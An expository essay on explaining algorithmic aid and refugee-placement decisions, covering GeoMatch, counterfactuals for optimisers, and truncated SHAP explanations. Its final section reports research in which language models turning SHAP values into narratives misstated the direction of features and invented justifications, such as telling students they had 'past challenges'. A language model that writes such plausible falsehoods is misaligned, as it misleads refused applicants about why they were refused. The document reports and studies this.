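The basic method comes from Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018), in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*. For every adult and every location, a model trained on refugees who went there in the past predicts the chance of finding work. The program then combines the adults in a family. If $a_{ij}$ is the chance of person $i$ in location $j$, family $g$ gets

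$$y_{gj} = 1 - \prod_{i \in g}(1 - a_{ij}),$$

the chance that at least one of them finds work. A husband with a chance of 0.40 and a wife with 0.30 get $1 - 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.58$. Finally, an optimiser assigns the families so that the average of these chances is as high as the capacities allow.

The formula assumes that family members' chances of employment are independent, which is doubtful for a couple who share childcare. It also makes the effect of one person's chance on the family's score depend on the other's. If the husband's chance is 0.80, raising the wife's by 0.10 adds only 0.02 to the score. If his chance is 0.10, the same increase adds 0.09. In Annie Moore, which counts the expected number of workers, it would add 0.10 in both cases. An explanation of the wife's prediction could therefore be faithful and still describe a number that hardly affects where the family goes.

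Much of what is public about the Dutch version comes from 35 documents released under freedom-of-information law. In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) analysed them with journalists from the Dutch platform Follow the Money. The Dutch version uses gradient boosting to predict whether a refugee will have any job in the first year after moving into municipal housing, and counts even a single day's work as success.

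The program then computes an "employment impact score" for each family and region. According to Alajak and colleagues, this score combines the family's chance of work, the placement's effect on future refugees' opportunities, and whether the region is already too full or too empty. Suppose a family's chance is 0.42 in one region and 0.40 in another, and places in both are worth the same to future arrivals. If the first region has recently taken more than its share, even a small adjustment for balance will put the second ahead. A month later, the order may reverse even though nothing about the family has changed.

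COA staff interview the refugee and then receive three suggested regions from GeoMatch. They can add up to three of their own, and a separate decision-maker chooses from the combined list. Staff do not learn from this procedure whether GeoMatch suggested a region because the family would do best there, because a better region has places reserved for others, or because the region is behind on its quota. An officer needs to know this before overriding the list. If the officer knows that an employer in another region wants to hire the father, that is a good argument against a suggestion based on the family's own prospects. It is a weaker argument if GeoMatch already predicted excellent prospects in that other region and gave the place to someone who needed it more.

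The government's public description also leaves out the other families. The entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024), describes the tool as finding the region with the "greatest chance of paid work" for the asylum seeker, a description that would be wrong for a family in A's position. The entry doesn't mention future arrivals or balance between regions.

### What the importance plots can show

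IPL's technical documentation contains a variable-importance plot for each of the 35 regions. Each plot is a global explanation that ranks the features by how much they influenced the model's predictions for that region. COA and IPL agreed not to give the plots to the staff who use GeoMatch. The documentation explains that focusing on individual predictions would give "an incomplete picture of what COA is trying to achieve with GeoMatch".

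The two-family example supports part of this reasoning, because a caseworker who looked only at A's predictions would misunderstand the placement. But the plots summarise each region's model, not any individual's prediction, and withholding them leaves staff with no explanation at all. If the predictions explain a placement only partly, the agency could add the missing information, as Annie Moore does by showing the score together with the loss to others.

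Alajak and colleagues combined the 35 plots and found that age and the month and year of assignment had the most influence across the regions. Country of origin, language, sex and marital status also ranked high. Work experience ranked low, even where one would expect it to matter. In Twente, which has a technical university, and around Eindhoven, a technology hub, experience in automation and IT had less than a fifth of the influence of factors such as age or marital status. They conclude that GeoMatch does not match people by skill in any meaningful way, and that it risks discriminating by ethnicity, sex and marital status.

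The plots are too weak to support the first conclusion. A feature's influence is totalled over all past cases, so a job history that few refugees have will rank low even if it greatly changes their prospects. Age can rank high because it applies to everyone and the trees can split it in many places. The plots also show the size of an influence but not its direction. Alajak and colleagues note that "male" ranks high and "female" doesn't appear, and infer that the model favours men. But "female" is probably missing only because a single yes-or-no column in the data covers both sexes. The model may well predict better chances for men, but the plots can't show it.

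The plots also describe each region's predictions separately, while a placement depends on the differences between regions. If being young adds the same amount to a family's predicted chance everywhere, age could top all 35 plots without affecting where anyone goes. IT experience could rank low everywhere and still decide a programmer's placement if it raises his chance only around Eindhoven. For the same reason, IPL can't use the plots to rule out discrimination. Sex or origin might change the predictions by different amounts in different regions and so make people more likely to be placed in some of them.

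A footnote in IPL's documentation provides better evidence. IPL projected that GeoMatch would save €5.3 million a year through lower benefits and higher taxes, but only €4.5 million without sensitive predictors such as religion and ethnicity. These savings result from the placements, so the difference shows that the sensitive features would affect who goes where. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the developers use ethnicity and religion only to check for discrimination. However, country of origin and language remain in the model, and the consultancy Berenschot warned in its risk assessment that they can stand in for ethnicity. COA could directly test how such features affect placements by changing one of them in past families' records, rerunning the predictions and matching, and counting how many families move to a different region.

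Some of the criticism concerns the training data and does not depend on the plots. The data leave out people who later moved to a second or third region, which removes evidence of bad matches. About 20% of refugees in the Netherlands relocate. The data also lack information on the regions' current demand for workers, so the model can only learn which kinds of people found work there before.

### Who gets the better place

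Alajak and colleagues also argue that GeoMatch sends refugees with weak prospects to regions where earlier refugees struggled. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, a summary of their findings, quotes Alajak as saying that a region goes to whoever has even a slightly higher chance of earning more there. The optimiser does not work this way. Family A has the higher chance in North, but family B gets the place because the optimiser compares how much each family would lose by going elsewhere.

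Their concern can still be justified, as an example in *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) shows. Two groups of 50 refugees compete for two locations with 50 places each. People in the first group have a 0.9 chance of finding work in the better location and 0.7 in the other. People in the second group have chances of 0.2 and 0.1. The first group would lose more by going to the worse location, so total employment is highest when everyone in the second group goes there. If each person's chance is their employability multiplied by the quality of the location, total employment is always highest when the least employable people go to the worst locations.

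Freund and colleagues found frequent unfair outcomes of this kind when they applied an optimiser to American and Dutch data. Random assignment also routinely failed their fairness tests. They then required each group to reach a minimum average chance of work. One of their two algorithms reduced total employment by at most about 1% under this rule, but could still treat very small groups unfairly. The second approximately met the minimum for every group, but reduced total employment by up to about another 1%. Under such a rule, a family may get a good region because its group would otherwise fall below the minimum, and an explanation of the family's own predictions would omit that reason.

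### The developers' case and the state of the pilot

Stanford University's *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions* gives the developers' account. Placement officers can accept, change or ignore any recommendation. IPL trains them on what the tool leaves out, reviews outcomes for key groups and studies cases where officers override it. When staff at one American agency began tracking recent placements in a spreadsheet to avoid overloading local offices, IPL added those figures to the GeoMatch screen. The figures gave officers information about the allocation itself, which no explanation of a prediction would have contained.

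Stanford University also points to audits that IPL completed before the Dutch pilot, but these did not settle every concern. According to Alajak and colleagues, the accounting firm Deloitte found that the model received more data than it needed, and its review did not cover some key safeguards. Staff can add up to three regions and a person makes the final choice, so the critics quoted by Utrecht University go too far when they say that GeoMatch eliminates human oversight altogether. Their more modest argument, that staff have the authority to disagree with GeoMatch but lack the information to know when they should, is stronger.

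GeoMatch is still a pilot. Alajak and colleagues write that it has been in a trial phase since 2025, and COA expects it eventually to help place more than 35,000 refugees a year. Utrecht University reports in its summary of the criticism that COA is still testing the tool and intends to introduce it on a large scale. Stanford University also describes the Dutch and Swiss projects as pilots.

### Explaining the optimiser

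The optimiser follows a known rule, which is to choose the placements with the best total that fit within the capacities. But the result depends on everybody's numbers, so family A can't tell from the rule alone what would have changed its placement. Several researchers have therefore extended counterfactual explanations from models to optimisers.

Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, do this for linear programmes, which have the form

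$$\min_x\; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \geq b,\; x \geq 0.$$

In a placement problem, $x$ records who goes where, $c$ contains the negatives of the predicted chances, and $A$ and $b$ express the capacities. The person asking for an explanation specifies which numbers may change and the desired result. The program looks for the smallest change that produces that result. Kurtz and colleagues define three kinds of answer. In the example, only B's chance in South may change.

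| Counterfactual | Condition | What family A would learn |
|---|---|---|
| weak | at least one best placement sends A to North | B's chance in South would have to be 0.45 |
| strong | every best placement sends A to North | B's chance in South would have to be above 0.45 |
| relative | some placement sends A to North and keeps the total close enough to the present best | no change is needed if the agency accepts a total of 0.80 |

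At exactly 0.45 the two placements tie at 1.05, and the software might still choose South, so a weak counterfactual doesn't guarantee a different placement. A strong counterfactual has no smallest change, because 0.451 is enough, 0.4501 is also enough, and so on. Both kinds are hard to compute in general, but a program can find a relative counterfactual in about the time it takes to solve the original problem.

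Kurtz and colleagues give an example from the World Food Programme, which uses linear programming to choose the cheapest food basket that meets people's nutritional needs. A supplier whose product is not in the basket can ask how far she would have to lower its price, or how she would have to change its nutritional content, for it to be included.

They also recommend a simpler method: force the desired result and report how much the expected total changes. Family A would be told, "Placing you in North would lower the expected total from 1.05 to 0.80." This takes one extra run of the optimiser and suits an officer who is considering an override. It also doesn't disclose B's predictions, whereas a counterfactual about B's chance in South would tell one refugee family how poor another family's prospects are.

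Inverse optimisation starts from a given solution and finds the smallest change in the numbers that would make it the best one. Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes*, apply it to past placements whose results are known. They change the predicted chances of employment as little as possible so that the best placement keeps everyone who found work where they were. They do this to keep an algorithm from doing worse than the earlier practice, but the same calculation can explain a placement.

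A counterfactual for the allocation requires a choice of distance, as one for a model does. A needs 0.25 more to get North. If the program minimises the sum of the absolute changes, it can put the whole 0.25 on any one of the four predictions or divide it among them. If it minimises the sum of squares, it changes all four by 0.0625. The chances in North and South become 0.6625 and 0.4375 for A, and 0.4875 and 0.2625 for B, so each family would lose 0.225 by going to South. That explanation would mean little to a refugee. Even the simpler statement that A's chance in North would have to be above 0.85 doesn't explain what about the family would raise it that far. Explaining that requires a second counterfactual, for the prediction model, and there may be no realistic one.

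Lee and colleagues also question the evidence that such optimisers raise employment. Bansak and colleagues estimated that theirs would raise it from 34% to 48% at an American agency and from 15% to 26% in Switzerland, but they calculated these gains from the model's own predictions. Those predictions may be wrong for people whom the optimiser sends to places where similar people rarely went before. This also affects explanations, because a family's placement may be best only according to an inflated prediction, and a counterfactual for the optimiser would be based on that same prediction.

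### When families and grants cannot be split

If every case takes up one place, a linear programme finds the best placement. Real families take up several places and have to stay together, so the problem becomes an integer programme, where the answers must be whole numbers. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) gives methods for finding exact counterfactuals for integer programmes, including when only the predicted values may change.

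1. Find the smallest change that makes some solution with the desired property at least as good as every rival on a list, which is empty at first.
2. Solve the original problem with the changed values.
3. If this turns up a better rival, add it to the list and go back to the first step. If not, stop.

For family A, the first round makes no change, and the optimiser returns the placement worth 1.05. The second round adds 0.25 to the placement that A wants. This produces a tie, so the search ends with a weak counterfactual.

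The problem becomes much harder when the limits can change too, such as the number of places a family takes up. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that finding a counterfactual is then $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, even if only one limit can change. No known method would be fast on every such problem, even on a computer that could solve any ordinary integer programme instantly. They tested their methods on the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit, much as an agency chooses among grants of different sizes. They found exact answers for up to 40 items within a few hours. By comparison, HIAS placed between 640 and 1,630 cases a year in the period that Ahani and colleagues studied.

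It is easier to find the nearest budget that could have included a given household. The program tries other budgets, starting with the closest, and solves the problem twice for each, once without restrictions and once with the household required. If the total values are equal, the household could have been selected at that budget. When grants differ in size, the nearest such budget may be smaller than the actual one. Suppose household A needs $300 and its grant has a value of 5, while household B needs $400 and its grant has a value of 7. A budget of $300 pays for A, a budget of $400 pays for B instead, and paying for both takes $700. At $400, "there was not enough money" would be a misleading explanation for A, because A would have received its grant from a budget of $300.

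*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) proposes an approximation for larger problems. The program generates many random changes to the numbers and trains a decision tree to separate those that give the desired result from those that don't. It then searches the tree for the smallest change that should work.

An ordinary decision tree suits this task badly because it splits on one number at a time, while the border between North and South for family A depends on all four predictions. That border is the line where both families would lose the same amount. Goerigk and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any number that must change in the best counterfactual ends up on a border of this kind, where two solutions tie or one of them only just fits within a limit. They therefore make the tree split along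 such borders. On knapsack and facility-location problems, their method found good counterfactuals much faster than the available alternatives.

The tree is a simplified stand-in for the optimiser, so it can be unfaithful in the same way as LIME's weighted sum. An agency can check a suggested change by running the real optimiser with it. This would show whether the change works, but not whether a smaller change would also work.

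### Cut-offs and advice that everyone follows

When all grants cost the same and go to the households with the highest scores, the optimiser applies a cut-off. Suppose 100 households apply, the budget covers 30, and the thirtieth has a score of 0.66. A household ranked 37th with a score of 0.62 would get aid if its score were above 0.66, if the budget covered seven more households, or if seven households ranked above it withdrew. A SHAP explanation of the 0.62 score does not show the cut-off, the budget or the household's rank.

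The budget explains more of a refusal when the household ranked close to the cut-off. A slightly larger budget would have changed the result for the household in 37th place, so lack of money is a large part of the reason it was refused. No likely increase would have reached a household in 95th place, and its own features explain the refusal better. An agency can cover both situations by giving the household's score and rank, the cut-off and the number of grants.

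Scarcity also undermines advice on recourse. Suppose five people apply for two places on a training course, with scores of 0.80, 0.70, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.64. A language certificate adds 0.07, so the agency tells each of the three refused applicants that a certificate would lift them above 0.70. The advice is correct for any one of them acting alone. If all three get the certificate, their scores rise to 0.75, 0.73 and 0.71. The two places now go to the applicants with 0.80 and 0.75, so the applicant with 0.70 loses her place and two of the three who got the certificate are still refused.

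A counterfactual changes one person's file and leaves everyone else's as it was. When the number of places is fixed, each applicant who gets in displaces another, so advice based on a counterfactual cannot work for everybody. Family A would get North if its chance there rose from 0.60 to just above 0.85 and family B's stayed the same. But if a training scheme raised both families' chances in North by 0.26, A would have 0.86 and B would have 0.81. Going to South instead of North would then lower B's chance by 0.61 and A's by only 0.36, so A would still go to South.

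Kurtz and colleagues make the same assumption when they let a supplier change only her own price and product. If two lentil suppliers both lower their prices as advised, one may still sell nothing, but the World Food Programme gets cheaper lentils. Competition among people who need help has no comparable benefit unless following the advice is useful in itself. A language certificate may help someone find work even if they don't get a place on the course, but moving house to gain points would probably just use up a family's money.

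An agency can make its advice reliable by promising a place to anyone who reaches the old cut-off by a certain date. In the training example, all five applicants would reach 0.70 or more, so the agency would need three extra places. If it can't pay for them, it should tell applicants that the certificate will improve their chances but that the cut-off may rise before they reapply.

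## What does a short explanation leave out?

Suppose an aid agency's model gives a household a need score of 0.65, and aid goes to every household that scores 0.53 or more. The explanation compares this household with a reference household that scores 0.25, so it has to account for a difference of 0.40. A program divides that difference among ten features.

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| many dependants | +0.09 |
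| poor roof | +0.08 |
| no regular wage | +0.07 |
| long illness in the family | +0.06 |
| unsafe water | +0.05 |
| no electricity | +0.05 |
| crowded rooms | +0.04 |
| remote village | +0.03 |
| owns a phone | −0.04 |
| owns goats | −0.03 |

Few caseworkers will read ten numbers for each of several hundred households, and a letter to the family has even less room. The agency therefore shortens the explanation to "many dependants, a poor roof and no regular wage".

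### From ten contributions to three reasons

Eight features raise the score by a total of 0.47. The three named ones supply 0.24 of that, or 51%, and the other five supply 0.23. Adding the three named contributions to the reference score gives 0.49, which is below the cut-off, so the stated reasons alone would not have earned the aid. The short list also omits the phone and the goats, which lower the score. If the phone belongs to a neighbour, the record is wrong, but neither the caseworker nor the family would know that the phone had affected the score.

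Third place depends on a gap of only 0.01. Suppose the program estimates the contributions by sampling, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.01. The standard error of the difference between two of them is then about 0.014, and the chance that illness overtakes the missing wage in any one run is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-0.01}{0.014}\right) \approx 0.24,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In about one run in four, the program would rank the two in the opposite order. Tree SHAP's exact values would avoid this.

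Consecutive positive contributions differ by 0.01 or less, so there is no numerical reason to stop at three. A form or a rule usually sets the length of the list. American lenders, for example, typically give no more than four reasons for a refusal, according to Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. One credit law sets that limit, and lenders also follow it when complying with another law that doesn't require it.

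The agency could instead merge features into broader reasons. Combining roof, water, electricity and crowding gives "housing" a contribution of 0.22. Housing, dependants and the missing wage then account for 0.38 of the 0.47, but a caseworker planning a home visit no longer knows which of the four housing entries to check. Merging can also hide a reason. If "livelihood" combines the missing wage with the goats, its contribution is only 0.04, which puts it behind illness, and the third-largest contribution disappears from the list. Broad names can also omit the direction of an effect. Barocas and colleagues note that the official guidance lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

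A list of separate reasons cannot show how they interact. If nearly all of the 0.17 points from the dependants and the roof depends on having both, the family would lose its aid by repairing the roof, even though, going by the list, it would lose only 0.08 points. The agency could show this interaction without a longer explanation by combining the two reasons into "many dependants under a poor roof", which would describe this model better.

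The three reasons also don't show how reliable the prediction is. If the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, about one in five households with a score of 0.65 has a true need below the cut-off. The caseworker could not tell this from "many dependants, a poor roof and no regular wage".

Finally, a short explanation rarely includes what the developers trained the model to predict. The Dutch version of GeoMatch counts a single day's work as success, but a refugee told that a region suits him because of his age and language is unlikely to guess this. An explanation also cannot include a fact that is missing from the data. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, give the example of a disease caused by smoking. If the dataset records age and blood pressure but not smoking, the explanation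 may include age as a reason instead.

### What a list of reasons assumes

Barocas and colleagues compare counterfactual explanations with the "principal reasons" that American credit law requires for a refusal, which are roughly the features that counted most against the applicant. Principal reasons serve as a justification, while counterfactuals serve as advice, and they can name different features. If a decision depended largely on race, for example, a counterfactual chosen to suggest easy changes might mention only income, and the applicant would never learn she had grounds for a complaint.

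Both kinds of explanation rely on the assumption that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant told to increase her income might wait for a raise, but her time in the job would also grow while she waited, so she may need less extra income than she was told. If she moved to a better-paid job instead, her time in the job would reset to zero, and she could be refused again. If the explanation left out length of employment, she had no way to know that she should protect it.

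The spread of the training data usually determines how much of one feature counts as equal to a given amount of another. A year in a job might count as equal to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for a particular applicant. Barocas and colleagues apply the same criticism to principal reasons, but this goes too far, because SHAP measures every feature in points of the score and so never has to compare dollars with years.

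An explanation also leaves out how acting on it could affect the rest of a person's life. Someone who stays in a job to satisfy a lender may give up better health insurance elsewhere, and a family that moves out of a relative's house to qualify for aid may lose the relative's help with the children.

The last assumption is that the model will stay the same until the person reapplies, keep giving better scores as a feature moves in the recommended direction, and produce only two possible results. Lenders, however, retrain their models regularly. A model may also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant advised to stay longer in a job could stay too long. Loans also come at different interest rates, and advice on how to get a high-interest loan may not help with getting a low-interest one. An agency that pays grants of several sizes would face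 the same problem.

Barocas and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how often the assumptions fail. Most of their arguments concern advice, which matters less when aid is based on need. Omitted features are still a problem in that case, because a family can correct only the entries it knows about.

To choose more helpful reasons, the lender would need to know enough about an applicant's health, family and plans to tell which change would suit her. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, since the lender would have to intrude on her privacy to respect her autonomy.

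### From "the model used this" to "this causes need"

In a hypothetical register of 1,000 households, half are poor. A charity has given water filters to 400 of the 500 poor households, and 100 of the other 500 have bought one. A model trained only on this feature learns that 80% of households with a filter are poor, compared with 20% of those without. Its explanation for a family with a filter would correctly name the filter as the reason for the high score.

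The filter raised the family's score, so the model would have given the family a lower score without it. But taking the filter away would leave the family just as poor and give them worse water. A programme manager who mistook a lower score for less poverty might cancel the filters because they appear among the main "drivers of poverty".

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* acknowledges that counterfactual statements describe only the system and need no causal knowledge of the world. Researchers nevertheless read more into explanations than they support. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists three kinds of claim found in published applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that increasing it by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. No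 standard attribution method supports any of these claims without strong extra assumptions.

Changing an input and rerunning the model is the best way to find out how a score depends on that input, but it does not solve this problem. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) shows that the effect of switching a feature on or off in a model does not in general match its effect in real life, and warns particularly about unrecorded causes.

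*FADO* (2026) presents five small simulated worlds in which SHAP values disagree with the real effects of changing a feature. It also offers a neural network, trained on many simulated datasets, that estimates those effects from a table of data. The paper then applies standard Tree SHAP to data from a randomized marketing trial, and the analysis highlights a feature that leaked the outcome. A field that staff fill in only after a decision would leak the outcome in the same way. The network may help spot such cases, but the accuracy of its estimates for a real register would depend on how well the simulations resemble that register.

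Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether ordinary people take the second step. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group received no information about AI. A second learned that an AI system had used nine factors to predict a salary below £30,000. The third also saw a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how well each factor predicts salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it.

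The counterfactuals made people significantly more willing to recommend action across the factors, but the prediction alone did not. The counterfactuals made no significant difference to how well people thought the factors predicted salary, so they seem to have changed beliefs about causes in particular. With about 30 people in each group, however, the study could have missed a small difference. In a second experiment, the counterfactuals had a weaker effect when people saw a notice that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes. An agency could add such a notice to its explanations at almost no cost.

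### The illusion of understanding

Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday things such as bicycles, and lower their estimates when they have to explain how those things work. This is the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for it among people reading SHAP explanations. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The predictions came from a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and were based on seven features. Red or blue shading showed how far each feature raised or lowered the predicted risk.

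Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online. They explored the explanations, wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and then saw their results. At several points they rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

| Average self-rating | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| after seeing only predictions | not asked | 4.33 |
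| after exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| after writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| after answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| after seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group lowered the rating they had given after exploring the explanations. The groups had answered an average of 2.85 and 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

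Part of this drop could have happened without an illusion, because anyone might feel less confident after a poor test result. The better evidence for an illusion is that the moderated group's ratings fell significantly after people tried to write down how the model worked, before they had seen any results. The online group, which spent less time writing, showed no significant fall at that point. Chromik and colleagues also did not test anyone's knowledge before showing the explanations, so we can't tell from the scores how much people learned from them. But the model was much simpler than most aid models, and the task resembled what caseworkers do when they try to work out how a system behaves from one case after another.

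Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, studied systems that answer questions about pictures. Half of their 160 participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw written explanations. For some questions, the system had received the picture in black and white, while the participants saw it in colour. The explanations still mentioned colours, and every answer to these questions was wrong. The explanations did not help people notice that the system couldn't detect colour. They generally raised people's opinion of its competence, whether or not it was working properly. The study tested written explanations of answers about pictures, so it suggests only that a list of household features might have a similar effect.

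In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants generally read correctly what an explanation contained, but when asked for something it did not contain, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. For example, some inferred a feature's importance from the shape of a curve showing how the score changes with that feature. More explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first tells the user what the current explanation cannot show and then offers one that can answer the question. In an online study with 316 participants, this chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

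Other research is more encouraging. In *Better Together?* (2024), people with no AI background discussed an AI system with a range of explanations available. The explanations improved their understanding and made them notice what they did not know, and they rated their own understanding accordingly. The paper cites earlier work in which dense explanations of a model's inner workings improved people's measured understanding but lowered their own estimates of it. This fits the idea that simplification produces the false confidence, but the experiments differ in too many ways to prove it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. Some formats help people predict what a model will do, while others have no effect or make their predictions worse.

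### Who chooses the reasons

Bordt and colleagues distinguish situations where everyone wants the same thing from those where interests conflict. A developer looking for faults wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that the customer cannot use against it.

They start from the claim that a complicated model contains no single true reason for an output. Different methods and settings often give different explanations, and there is no general principle for deciding which is correct. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. The organisation that provides the explanation can therefore choose whichever defensible one it prefers, and the person who receives it can't object that the choice was wrong, even though the explanation was meant to help them challenge the organisation's decision.

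Aid agencies and welfare offices fall between these situations. An agency and its caseworkers both want to find mistakes in the register, but when a refused family appeals, the agency may want to avoid the work of a review or the embarrassment of an error. Barocas and colleagues add that an organisation holds this power even when it means well, because somebody has to decide which features to leave out. They recommend that organisations at least disclose how they select reasons, and suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

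Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for an auditor looking for discrimination, but a refused applicant usually can't run the model, and an explanation may be her only clue that the agency recorded her household wrongly. An agency also doesn't need the one correct explanation method to limit its own freedom. If it fixes the method, the reference case and the number of reasons before it sees any applications, it can no longer pick a convenient explanation for a particular family. Its choice of model would still influence the reasons, and a bad rule would still be bad for everyone, but outsiders could examine it.

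### When a few reasons are enough

People seldom want a complete list of causes. Karimi and colleagues cite a review of the social sciences by the computer scientist Tim Miller, who concluded that "why?" usually means "why this rather than that?" A refused family may be asking why the neighbours got aid. Suppose the neighbours are the household that scored 0.65, and the refused family differs from them only in having few dependants and a sound roof. Those two features then account for the whole difference between the scores, whether or not they interact. The other eight features are the same for both families, so an explanation can leave them out without loss.

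A decision sometimes depends on only a few features even though the model uses many. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) measure this by counting the fewest features that must be set to their reference values to change the result. If a normal credit history would have been enough to reverse a loan refusal, the count is one, however many other features the model uses. They found that the count is already low for most common types of model, and they trained models to lower it further without losing accuracy.

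Suppose that the features of the household with ten contributions do not interact. Resetting the feature with the largest contribution lowers the score only to 0.56, so no single feature is decisive. Resetting both the dependants and the roof lowers it to 0.48, which is below the cut-off. The statement "With few dependants and a sound roof, this household would not have received aid" is therefore completely true of the model, and it is shorter than the list of three reasons. But these two features would be a poor answer to "what was enough to earn the aid?", because raising the reference household's score to the cut-off takes at least four features.

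Eleven pairs would reverse the result, so the agency still has to choose one, and it also has to choose the reference. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the cut-off. Sun and colleagues prefer typical values, citing experiments in which people who made up their own counterfactuals described typical members of the other group instead of borderline cases. A typical case may be easier to picture, but a borderline one is more useful to someone who narrowly missed out.

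An agency can also show a few reasons first and keep the rest available. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that seeing an overview before detailed explanations of single cases can help people understand a model better. It also describes an experiment with 199 online workers, who understood an admissions model better when they could interact with it than when they saw a fixed display. For the household, the caseworker's screen could open with the three reasons, expand to all ten contributions, and let the caseworker change an entry and rerun the model.

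The interviews by Xuan and colleagues suggest that adding layers of explanation will not correct a misunderstanding caused by the first. The opening screen should therefore state the explanation's limits, for example: "These three features account for about half of what raised the score. Two others lowered it. These features show how the model estimated need, and may not be what made the family poor."

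## Can a language model explain a recommendation faithfully?

A caseworker may find a paragraph easier to use than a list of ten contributions, and a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write one in seconds. An agency can use the language model to put another model's SHAP values into words, in which case the paragraph should match those values. It can also give the language model the case files and have it both recommend who should get help and explain why, but then there are no attributions to compare the explanation with.

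### Putting attributions into words

*NEURON* (2026) reports clinical tests in which written narratives scored 0.81 on a set of human-centred criteria, compared with 0.56 for the raw SHAP values. The features mentioned in the narratives accounted for 94% of the total attribution, but a narrative can mention a feature and still get the direction of its effect wrong.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe and test the usual procedure.

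1. A predictive model scores the applicant, and SHAP divides the score among the features.
2. A program picks the three features with the largest values, positive or negative.
3. It puts them into a prompt with the applicant's profile, the typical values among accepted applicants, the predicted probability and the cut-off.
4. The language model writes an explanation addressed to the applicant.

The prompt includes the profile because a language model can't write a coherent account from SHAP values alone. But the model can also use the profile to generate reasons that don't come from the SHAP values. One narrative written for a loan applicant described 48 months as far longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants. The comparison is sensible, but the SHAP value reflects it only if the developers used approved applicants as the reference.

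Narratives also link features as causes and effects, which SHAP values do not. For the invented household with many dependants and a poor roof, a language model might write, "With so many children to feed, the family cannot afford to repair its roof." Both features are in the explanation and did raise the score, but the link between them comes from the language model's general knowledge, and the predictive model may contain no such link.

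Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions based on datasets about credit, employment and education. A sixth language model extracted each explanation's claims about the main features, and a program compared them with the SHAP values. The team checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

| Language model | Feature values correct | Direction of influence correct | Order of importance correct |
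|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of direction errors, the narrative presented something in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal, which the team calls a plausible falsehood. In the employment data, for example, having one to five years of experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because more experience sounds better. Because more women than men had this amount of experience, the narratives stated the direction of the most important feature correctly for 70% of men but only 37% of women.

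Language models also invented reasons when the real ones did not seem to fit the decision. In a third of the student cases, all three leading features pointed towards passing, but the student still had to take remedial classes because the cut-off was a 10% predicted risk of failing. Two of the models then presented favourable features as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed past challenges. The same problem can easily arise when an aid applicant is refused. If all her main features raised her need score but the money ran out just above her in the ranking, a language model cannot truthfully justify the refusal from those features.

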